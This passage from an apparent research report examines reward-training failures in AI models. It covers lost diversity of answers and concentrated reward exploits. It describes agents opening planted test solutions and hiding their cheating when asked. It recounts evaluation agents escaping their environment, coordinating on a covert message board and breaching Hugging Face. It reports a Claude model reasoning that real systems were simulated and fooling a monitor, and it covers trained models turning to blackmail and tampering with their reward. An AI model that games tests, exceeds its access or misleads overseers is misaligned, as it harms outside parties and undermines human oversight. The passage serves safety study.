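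A loss of variety in opinions is harder to judge. On a set of prompts about contested topics, the variety of answers from Olmo 3's reasoning version fell by 78%, but pairs of its answers still contradicted each other more often than they agreed. So a model that words its answers similarly hasn't necessarily settled on one view, though Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected different views or confusion.

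### How much comes from reward training?

Olmo 3's developers published versions of it from every stage of training, so researchers can see at which stages it lost variety. Two versions went through supervised fine-tuning on sample answers, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety by how far apart the answers' embeddings were. The table shows the average changes over 15 tasks, as percentages of the base model's variety.

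| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss came from imitation, not from pursuing a reward. The Think version had learned from the answers of just two other models. Instruct's fine-tuning started from that narrowed version but used a wider range of sources, and it restored a good part of the variety. By contrast, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. Differences in training data probably explain some of the disagreement.

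However, the table doesn't rule out reward training as a cause of lost variety. Think imitated two models that had been through reinforcement learning, and it may have picked up a narrowness which that training caused. RL-Zero's rewards came mainly from tasks such as mathematics and code, with none for creative writing, so its 93% is little evidence of how rewards based on people's taste affect variety. On the school mathematics problems, where Instruct had a direct reward, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's variety.

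Hamilton and Mimno's search for the lighthouses also suggests that the later stages of training are partly responsible. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's post-training data contained any of the 11 words. They made up 3% of the stories used for fine-tuning, 8% of those for DPO and 11% of those for reinforcement learning. Many of the other stories involved copyrighted characters or adult content. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that models learn to avoid such material and fall back on the few stories that seem safe. Nobody has tested this by removing the lighthouse stories and retraining the model.

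Word counts were enough to detect the goblins, but they could miss a loss of variety in meaning, and for Olmo 3 they would have suggested an improvement. When its reasoning version wrote stories, its score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. It was telling much the same story in many different ways.

Users' habits contribute too, because people tend to ask for one answer and accept it. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't solve the problem alone, but the change they tested was switching off the model's reasoning. Changing the request works better. In the earlier example, a user who asked the trained model for ten different openings might well get them. *Verbalized Sampling* recommends asking for several answers and their probabilities. This made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times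 as varied as those requested one at a time, though the gain over simply asking for a list was only 6% to 20%.

Even that small advantage may not hold elsewhere. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested both methods on simple questions with many possible answers. With GPT-4o, a hundred answers covered 93% of the possibilities when the prompt asked only for a list and 87% when it also asked for probabilities. With a small Llama model, the figures were 92% and 94%.

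Rewording the request also has limits. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to avoid clichés or to choose something other models wouldn't, the share of classifiable metaphors that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. A person who receives one good story also has no particular reason to ask for more.

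## Are concentrated exploits noticed and repaired?

Concentrated exploits are usually easy to recognize once someone reads the relevant transcript of an agent's reasoning and actions. But finding that transcript can take months, and the people who find it may not realize how serious it is. In late May 2026, OpenAI staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The company did not find evidence that its agents had broken into another company's systems until July 20. Developers can often close a loophole within days, but an agent that has learned to look for loopholes may find another.

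### Recognizing cheating

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in June 2025 that recent frontier models were reward hacking. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) write that in METR's cases, models exploited the scoring system or tests they could see instead of completing the task. They also caution that the cases came from particular tasks and don't show how often frontier models cheat in general.

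Later researchers planted shortcuts to measure how often agents used them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) added a folder containing the solution and the tests to the agent's workspace in 89 programming and command-line tasks. A sensor recorded every time an agent opened those files, so nobody had to judge whether it had done so.

The transcripts leave little doubt about what the agents were doing. Kimi K3 wrote "JACKPOT!" when it found the solution. Claude Opus 5 told the user in its final report that it had read the tests, and offered to redo the task without them. Other agents were more evasive. After a warning about unintended solutions, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that copying the planted solution was legitimate problem-solving. GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder, but reasoned that running the files might still be allowed.

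The table gives the share of tasks on which each agent opened the planted files, under four sets of instructions.

| Model | No warning | Avoid unintended solutions | Don't access solutions or tests | Don't read this folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
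| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

Naming the shortcut nearly eliminated its use by most models, but developers can only name shortcuts they know about. Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition, and under it the agents still opened the files on 12–60% of tasks. These figures are lower bounds on cheating because the sensor can't detect any other exploit. But the first column may overstate misbehaviour, because a notice in the folder described its contents without forbidding agents to open them, and an agent could open a file without using the answer. Each agent tried each task only once per condition, so most of the larger percentages are uncertain by about ten points either way.

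Cheating rates vary widely between tests. Roth and colleagues gave four of the models tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so nobody could pass honestly, and the models cheated on 78–100% of them. On another benchmark, the same four cheated at most 2% of the time. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) caught all five models it tested trying to cheat in cybersecurity tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for one of them, GPT-5.4.

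At a rate of 14.1%, a tester who reads 20 random transcripts has a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. For version B, the tester would need to read 2,720 answers to have the same chance. So exploits in tests like these aren't rare, and testers can notice them with little effort. Exploits can also account for most of a model's apparent success. METR (2026) detected a higher cheating rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a person. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

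A tester has to read the agent's actions as well as its reasoning. CyberScoop quotes AISI's finding that models often cheated without reasoning about it in writing and didn't reliably admit it when asked. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time when asked about it afterwards.

### The Hugging Face incident

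In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. Agents running on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The table follows the technical report on the incident that OpenAI published in August.

| Date | What happened or came to light | OpenAI's response |
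|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents continued to use the message board in June |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents in an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
| July 4–6 | Agents overloaded an internal software server, and staff discovered that someone had taken administrator-level control of it | Staff took the server offline, rebuilt it and restricted agents' access |
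| July 7 | | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet by a new route | None |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a breach | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data |
| July 19 | A security tool reported unusual activity | Staff began stopping ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later |
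| July 20 | Credentials that the agents had obtained matched ones stolen from Hugging Face's users | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked ExploitGym entirely |
| July 21 | | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |

OpenAI connected its agents to the breach eight weeks after the first sighting and a week after the attack ended. By comparison, it began withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update four days after release. The exploit was still conspicuous. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, and Hugging Face discovered the breach before OpenAI knew its agents were involved.

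OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response, but it doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the run continue on June 27. One plausible reason is that ExploitGym is a hacking test, so its agents are supposed to attack machines. A program that probes other machines would be alarming on most company networks, but here staff had to notice that the agents were attacking the wrong machines.

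The July 5 response suggests a similar problem. Staff recognized a serious security breach and repaired the server, but the leaders responsible for detection and response didn't know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. They treated the incident as a software weakness, and two days later the same kinds of agents were working on the same kinds of tasks.

Even after the transcripts were available, investigators described the motive differently. OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, examined about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from July 7–13. They said that the agents could already produce an answer to any task, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to get the automatic scorer to accept those answers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish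 reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). About 700 of the 1,200 agents that used the message board joined the attack.

The right repair depends on what the agents are trying to do. If they are trying to get solutions, developers can keep the solutions out of the test environment, but that won't be enough when agents already have answers and are trying to fool the scorer.

### Searching old transcripts

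The Hugging Face incident had a victim that could report it, but Anthropic found several of its own incidents, which it reported in 2026, only by searching old records. In these, Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. These incidents are less clearly reward exploits, since Claude was looking for a hidden piece of text as instructed, though in systems it had no permission to enter.

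Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The incidents involved six runs, so someone reading transcripts at random would have needed to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance of finding one of those runs. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January, in a set of transcripts the search had missed.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity. The incidents involved seven runs, or about one for every 1.3 million flagged transcripts. Nobody could have checked so many false alarms without an automated reviewer.

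The transcripts were also hard to interpret at first, even after they were found. On July 30, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because Claude had kept writing that the internet it could see was simulated. Researchers later reran the most serious case, involving Claude Mythos 5, from several points in the transcript, giving the model clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks Claude interpreted the evidence in a way that allowed it to continue.

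A new monitor that reads models' reasoning also missed the Mythos 5 case. Like the first investigators, it accepted the model's claims about a simulation and concluded that nothing real was at risk. In Anthropic's tests, its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught the behaviour.

### Closing a loophole

The simplest repair is to block a known exploit, and OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. It did this on July 5 and 6. The rebuilt server came online early on July 6, and 47 hours later agents reached the internet through a different weakness. The evaluations had resumed only on July 7, so this took the agents about a day at most.

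Closing loopholes one at a time may achieve little. Suppose a task has no honest solution and, before reward training, an agent uses each of five loopholes once in 1,000 attempts and otherwise fails. An exploit scores 1 and a failure scores 0. With β = 0.1, the best model multiplies the probability of each exploit by e^10, or about 22,000, before rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1.

| What developers do before training | Share of attempts that use an exploit after training |
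|---|---|
| Leave all five loopholes open | 99.1% |
| Close four of the five | 95.7% |
| Close all five | 0% |

If developers close four of the five loopholes, the agent still cheats almost every time, because the remaining one is the only way to score. If they close all five only after training, the agent itself is unchanged, so it will still try a loophole on 99% of its attempts but fail every time.

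Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found behaviour like this in real coding models. Gui ran each model three times on each of 20 tasks from three large open-source projects, after removing the known ways to look up the answers. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest tasks. The closed environment prevented these attempts from succeeding.

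Gui attributes these attempts to a shortcut the models learned in training environments where answers were available. That is plausible, but Gui didn't train any models to test it. Gui also counts as attempts some searches that an engineer might make for ordinary reasons, such as looking through installed software. Still, a repair that protects one environment leaves the agent free to search in the next, which may have weaker protection.

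### Removing the incentive

In the example, developers could leave all five loopholes open and give the agent a score of 1 for reporting that the task can't be done. If the untrained agent reports this on 10% of attempts, the trained agent uses an exploit on only 5% of attempts, down from 99%. But developers have to know which tasks are impossible, because an agent that earns the same score for giving up on a solvable task will learn to give up.

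OpenAI's evidence suggests that impossible tasks played a large part in the attack. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to join the message board. OpenAI didn't rerun the evaluation without the unsolved tasks, so this strong association doesn't prove that removing them would have prevented the attack.

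The incentive had also been present in training. In one case, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent obtained the original, copied it and received a positive reward. OpenAI found that cheating became more common during the training runs behind the incident, and that in one of those runs agents increasingly probed parts of their environment that they weren't supposed to use. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that this happened particularly when the intended tools were missing or broken.

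In the same training run, agents sent unauthorized messages at a fairly constant rate, but the share of serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. A developer who only counted unauthorized messages would have missed this increase.

Developers can't simply stop rewarding all unusual behaviour. OpenAI points out that users sometimes want a capable agent to find a hidden shortcut, which makes it hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from exploits during training. Its training runs are also so large that some tasks inevitably have faulty tools or missing files. Penalizing visible signs of cheating can also make cheating harder to see, because training then favours cheating without those signs.

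Sometimes no incentive is apparent. In its reward training, Anthropic found examples of the kind of biased reasoning Mythos 5 had shown, but they didn't become more frequent as training went on. Anthropic has continued to fix or remove training environments that reward misbehaviour, but it couldn't identify a single cause of this failure, whereas OpenAI had traced the goblins to one reward.

### Changing the learned tendency

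A third approach is to train the model to behave differently. Anthropic added more alignment training to its reward training and found less biased reasoning on a separate test. It also recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, where Mythos 5 took a seriously harmful action in about 80% of runs and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models took the harmful action only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their behaviour in a real system could be better or worse.

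Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried this kind of repair on ten failures. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods, try them on open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters, and improve them for up to 48 hours. Each attempt involved about half an hour of training on one graphics processor. A separate program tested the result on three to five benchmarks for each failure and calculated

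share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average would be 60%, but the geometric mean would be zero. The agents therefore had to improve scores on every benchmark. The program also rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

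According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed 26–96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the improvement didn't generalize when the agents optimized only one benchmark, and closing a single loophole seems to have the same weakness.

Some of the ten failures are broad and others are narrow. Sycophancy, unsupported claims, social bias and hidden uncertainty can affect a large share of ordinary answers, as diffuse drift does. Jailbreaks and prompt injection require unusual inputs, such as a disguised harmful request or an instruction hidden in a document. Deception, privacy violations, power seeking and reward hacking depend more on the situation. Anthropic describes all ten as narrow compared with failures in its commercial models.

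The results are weak evidence that drift is harder to train away. On sycophancy, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap in the comparisons that Chen and colleagues report, while on deception it closed 85% on average. But the tests for the two failures used different benchmarks and target models, so the sycophancy tests may have been harder.

The agents outperformed 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to propose a method but no chance to test and revise it. Claude Sonnet 5 also worked for 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training, and found a method that closed 65% of the gap on behavioural tests, compared with 72% for the released version.

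These results are weak evidence about agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. In the main study, the model with the reward-hacking problem had only about 2 billion parameters and wasn't working for hours with other agents. More importantly, the team didn't test whether the improvements survive further reward training on other tasks. If those tasks still reward exploits, reward hacking could return.

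The automated researchers also cheated in 39 of their 1,601 attempts (2.4%), according to the team, which confirmed the cases after a monitor checked every attempt. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for the failure it addressed, and none was among the methods that the team reported. The team caught the cheating because it had planned from the start to review every transcript, but it acknowledges that agents trying harder to avoid detection might have escaped.

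Instructions can also suppress a tendency without removing it. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the exercise when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol stopped opening the planted files once the instructions forbade solution and test files. But the evaluations that led to the attack on Hugging Face used none of OpenAI's production safeguards, because they were meant to measure what the models could do without those safeguards.

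### Who can stop a run

A conspicuous exploit is easier to stop only if someone looks at the evidence, understands it and has the authority to act. At OpenAI, people looked at some of the evidence in May and June, but they didn't grasp its significance or stop the agents. By July 19 the company was treating the evidence as urgent, and staff began stopping the runs within hours, but the attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier.

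OpenAI has since extended automatic monitoring of models' reasoning and actions to training and evaluations. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and the most serious alerts page someone, at any hour, who can end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

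OpenAI estimates that the current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company made this estimate after it knew what to look for, and Anthropic's experience shows that a model's reasoning can mislead such a monitor. The rule about pausing may matter more. On June 27, staff had already traced the alert to agents using the message board to move through the network, so they had no grounds to call it false. If the rule had applied to that kind of alert then, staff would have had to pause the run two weeks before the attack.

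## Can one kind of failure turn into the other?

Each kind of failure can turn into the other, so it is hard to rank them separately. A model that learns a few exploits in training may also misbehave in situations where those exploits are useless, although some models do this far more readily than others. Developers can also turn exploits into drift by capping the reward. The cap removes most of the extra reward for extreme outputs, so further gains have to come mainly from small changes to ordinary answers. Capping is worthwhile if those changes improve the answers, but it can make things worse if they don't.

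### From one exploit to many

An exploit that starts out rare can soon become routine. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks in which an agent can do the job within the rules but earns more reward by breaking them. In one kind, the agent may make only a limited number of calls to an outside service, but exceeding the limit lets it finish more work. Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on a mixture in which only 25% of tasks rewarded violations. After 128 training updates, the model earned extra reward by breaking the rules in 97.9% of its attempts at a call-limit task. Across the experiments, violations also appeared on tasks where the untrained model had shown none.

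The other 75% of the mixture did little to weaken the habit. One likely reason is that ordinary tasks can permit the same actions that the conflicting tasks forbid, so training on ordinary tasks rewards those actions too.

Whether a model also starts using exploits it has never practised depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* fine-tuned open models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit in coding problems, then tested them on 13 other kinds. GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B were about equally able to find the new exploits, each finding about 35% when asked to look for them. But GPT-OSS had acquired a much stronger tendency to use them without being asked, using about 25% compared with fewer than 5% for Qwen.

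EleutherAI formed a similar impression of the Qwen family from reward training. The 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions learned to exploit very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. With only two families, the experiments can't show which difference between them matters. But they show that a developer can't assume from what happened in someone else's model that an exploit will stay narrow or that it will spread.

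### From cheating to sabotage

A more worrying possibility is that a model trained to cheat will also misbehave in ways unrelated to cheating, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The best-known evidence that exploits can cause it comes from a 2025 Anthropic paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), Anthropic's researchers trained models on coding tasks with exploitable tests, and the models that learned to exploit the tests also reasoned about harmful goals, sabotaged AI safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims.

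Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so a correct program would fail. The instructions described ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test could run. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so on nearly every attempt.

The pair then tested the models in situations that offered no such exploits. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop its owners installing a system that detects misaligned AI. In another, it was a trading assistant that could expand its role by framing a colleague for a financial violation. An automated auditor also tested the models in 101 other scenarios. Averaged over ten measures of misbehaviour, the five training runs in which models learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Their scores had risen as the models learned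 to cheat, and runs without cheating showed no similar rise.

The blackmail isn't diffuse drift, because it isn't a small change and training didn't reward it. But it weakens the argument that concentrated exploits are safer because their damage stays in the tasks where the exploit works.

The effect can occur without reward training. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) produced broad misbehaviour by having models imitate examples of cheating on harmless tasks. But some open models have learned to exploit a wide range of coding tasks and still behaved normally in tests of their character.

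Jose and Stastny suspect that the connection comes from the text models first train on, where cheating and other wrongdoing presumably go together. If so, a developer might break it by presenting the cheating as legitimate. Inoculation prompting does this by telling the model in its training instructions that exploiting the tests is acceptable. Jose and Stastny's models still learned to cheat under these instructions, but they misbehaved elsewhere about as little as models that had never cheated.

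Anthropic also found that inoculation was the most reliable remedy it tried, although Jose and Stastny note that a separate replication with open models showed no measurable benefit. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), one of the papers that introduced the method, applied it to both sycophancy and code that games its tests.

Giving the model the same message before reward training increased its misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that described exploits as a helpful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then said it approved of exploits, even under hostile cross-examination. After it learned to cheat, however, its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misbehaviour, above every run without the documents. A developer who had only asked the model for its opinion would have expected less misbehaviour.

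The documents did work when they created a new association. Llama read that models which exploit tests favour consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. Once it had learned to cheat, it became more consequentialist. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can form new associations more easily than they can override existing ones, at least for the one model tested and at this scale of training.

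### Repairs that hide the problem

Some fixes turn broad misbehaviour back into a narrow failure, which can be harder to find. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

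The team found the same pattern when it trained models on a mix of ordinary conversations and insecure code. Training on insecure code alone causes broad misbehaviour. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, but the rate rose to 22.3% when the instructions asked for the answer as a piece of Python text. If one user in 10,000 gave such an instruction, a tester would need to read about 134,000 random answers for a 95% chance of seeing a misaligned one.

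Later training on as many as 10,000 harmless conversations didn't remove the effect either. Inoculation had a similar effect, in that instructions resembling the inoculating one could still trigger misbehaviour, even if they meant the opposite.

These experiments trained models by imitation, and neither insecure code nor poisonous recipes are reward exploits. Inoculation left less hidden misbehaviour when the model trained on its own outputs, as it does in reward training. But Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic also found misbehaviour confined to certain contexts in a model that was trained on exploits and then on human preferences. All three repairs did reduce misbehaviour, so they may still be worth using, as long as nobody treats a clean result on the standard questions as proof that the problem has gone.

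### From flattery to tampering

Mild failures might also lead to severe ones. Wang and colleagues see their categories of exploit as a progression from flattery to altering tests. In their account, a model learns from each shortcut that satisfying the evaluator is easier than doing the task.

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024) is the classic test of this idea. It trained models on a series of increasingly serious exploits, beginning with flattery, and then gave them a chance to rewrite their own reward function. The models occasionally did so, in well under 1% of trials, without having been trained to.

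*Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) repeated the series with a different model, GPT-4o mini. At each of four stages, the model attempted a task and trained on its successful attempts before moving to the next. The final task, rewriting the reward, was used only for testing. With standard training, the model never rewrote it. The researchers stopped two of the three runs after the second stage because what the model had learned wasn't carrying over to later stages. The model sometimes rewrote the reward when trained with a variant that let it try a task several times in a row before training on the result. The experiments were small, but they suggest that the training method matters as much as the starting point.

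Since then, agents have tampered with tests and broken out of evaluations without being led there by training on flattery, so the series matters less as a warning that tampering is possible. It also remains weak evidence that drift causes tampering, because the models trained on several intermediate exploits as well as flattery. Nobody has shown that sycophancy made an ordinary assistant, such as GPT-4o in April 2025, more likely to tamper with anything. Mild habits can spread, as the habit of mentioning goblins did from one personality to others in OpenAI's models, but that habit stayed mild.

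### Capping the reward

Developers can deliberately cause the opposite conversion. If the training program caps scores at 3, version B's thousand additional 100-point answers add only 0.001 × 3 = 0.003 to the average, instead of 0.1. Version A's drift still adds almost the full 0.1, over 30 times as much as the exploits, because only about 0.2% of its ordinary answers score above 3.

The effect on a trained model depends on how hard the developers train it after introducing the cap. The assistant from which versions A and B came produces 100 exploits a day before further training. The table applies the exponential rule for the best model to that assistant.

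| Training | Rise in ordinary scores | Exploits a day | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, until the average rises by 0.1 | 0.022 | 880 | 0.0014 |
| Cap at 3, same β (about 46) | 0.022 | 107 | 0.0002 |
| Cap at 3, same KL divergence | 0.053 | 117 | 0.0014 |
| Cap at 3, until the capped average rises by 0.1 | 0.10 | 134 | 0.005 |

If the developers keep the same penalty per nat, β, the cap adds no drift and prevents nearly all the new exploits by taking away the reward for them. But the average score then rises by only 0.02, and the developers may decide that the training isn't working. If they continue until the capped average has risen by 0.1, the additional training makes ordinary answers drift more than four times as far as they would have without the cap.

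*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to limit extreme rewards. The researchers trained Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, and asked DeepSeek-V3 to compare the trained model's answers with those it gave before reward training. The win rates below are adjusted for DeepSeek-V3's tendency to prefer longer answers.

| Reward used in training | Win rate against the earlier model | Length of answers, relative to before |
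|---|---|---|
| Unchanged score | 0.1% | 2.2 times |
| Score limited to one standard deviation either side of the running average | 0% | 3.4 times |
| Score rescaled by the lowest and highest seen so far | 67% | 1.3 times |
| σ(score − score of a reference answer) | 71% | 1.3 times |

The last method, Preference as Reward, uses the function σ from the Bradley–Terry model to convert every score to a reward between 0 and 1. An answer that scores 100 points therefore earns at most 0.5 more than one that scores the same as the reference answer. The reward rises fastest around the reference answer's score, where most of the model's answers lie at first, and flattens above it.

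The limit in the second row probably failed because it rose with the running average, which rose as the model's scores did. When the team tried fixed limits, lower ones gave more protection.

Even with the two successful methods, answers became about a third longer. That could be drift, or the longer answers could be more helpful. The experiment shows that limiting extreme rewards can prevent a collapse in quality. But Fu and colleagues didn't count exploits separately from small changes, so we can't tell how much drift replaced the exploits.

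A cap is no help against a coding agent that edits its tests, because a pass/fail reward already has a ceiling of 1 and the exploit reaches it. Shen tried subtracting a fixed penalty whenever the record of an agent's actions showed a violation. For rule-keeping to become the better strategy, the penalty has to exceed

best reward with a violation − best reward without one.

On 32 unfamiliar tasks, training with the penalty raised the share of attempts that finished the task without a violation from 53.1% to 89.1%, and the agents did as much real work as before. But the penalty only partly undid violations that a model had already learned, and it requires a check that can recognize violations.

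### KL penalties and groups of reward models

A stronger KL penalty reduces both failures, but it reduces extreme exploits faster. In the example, drift is proportional to 1/β, while the number of exploits grows with e^(100/β). Without a cap, doubling β from 46 to 92 would halve the drift from 0.022 to 0.011 and cut the additional exploits by three quarters, from about 780 a day to about 200. The remaining failure would be more diffuse. Weakening the penalty does the reverse. At β = 10, ordinary answers would drift by 0.1 and 69% of all answers would be exploits.

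In experiments by Fu and colleagues, raising β, the penalty on divergence, from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate. Developers who fix the total divergence instead of the penalty don't get the same protection if the rewards are heavy-tailed.

Another common defence is to use an ensemble, which averages the scores of several reward models. Suppose one of five models gives an exploit 100 points and the others give it 0. The exploit's average score is then 20, so at β = 46 it would grow from 100 answers a day to about 155 instead of 880. If all five models make the same mistake, the average is still 100 and the exploit would still grow to 880.

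The same arithmetic applies to small errors. If each model's error has an independent part with standard deviation s and a part that all k models share, averaging leaves

average error = shared error + independent error of size s/√k.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training on a proxy close to the true reward brings real gains, and uses this to calculate how quickly the performance of an ensemble of reward models improves as it grows. But adding models brings their average closer to the true reward only if their errors differ. Averaging a hundred models would shrink the independent part of their error to a tenth of its size, while a 0.2-point preference for agreeing with the user would still be 0.2 points if every model had learned it from the same raters.

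An ensemble should therefore do best against exploits that fool only one model, and worst against drift that comes from the raters. But *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it, because several real exploits fool every model in the ensemble. Models that start from the same pretrained model can share its blind spots even if they later train separately, so the paper also tested ensembles whose members were pretrained separately.

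*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tried a group of language models as judges for school mathematics problems. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single judge, and accuracy improved at first. Later in training, as with the single judge, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, because the model had found ways to get high scores from every judge in the group.

Fu and colleagues got a better result by averaging the weights of several reward models instead of their scores. The trained model won 61% of comparisons with its earlier version, and its answers became only a fifth longer. This result was still slightly worse than those from the two bounded rewards.

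### When one drift replaces another

Removing one fault from a reward can also create a new drift in a trait that nobody was trying to change. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on scores from a reward model and subtracted points for length to stop answers growing. The answers got shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

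A small calculation shows how this can happen even if the reward contains no term for confidence. Suppose length and confidence both follow bell curves with standard deviation 1 and have a correlation of −0.5, perhaps because doubts and qualifications take up space. With β = 1, the best model moves each trait by

reward per unit of length × covariance of that trait with length.

If the reward gives 0.2 points per unit of length, answers get longer by 0.2 and less confident by 0.1. A penalty of 0.6 per unit changes the reward to −0.4, so answers get shorter by 0.4 and more confident by 0.2. The developers penalize only length, but the shorter answers available to the model are also more confident.

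Teams could easily miss the side effect because they usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers, where they can confirm that it no longer favours length. But the trained model will write different answers, and its confidence shows only in those. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the fixed collection can always distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the problem elsewhere, even if the testers know the true value of every answer. None of 30 published works on such corrections reported the evidence needed to tell the difference. The researchers recommend optimizing at least two different models against the corrected reward and measuring how their length, confidence and sycophancy change.

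### Is the trade worth making?

Whether a cap is better depends mostly on how the additional drift affects true value. The first and last rows of the earlier table show that the cap prevents about 750 exploits a day and moves ordinary answers by another 0.078 points. If the reward's errors are independent of true value, that movement improves the answers, so the cap is better on both counts.

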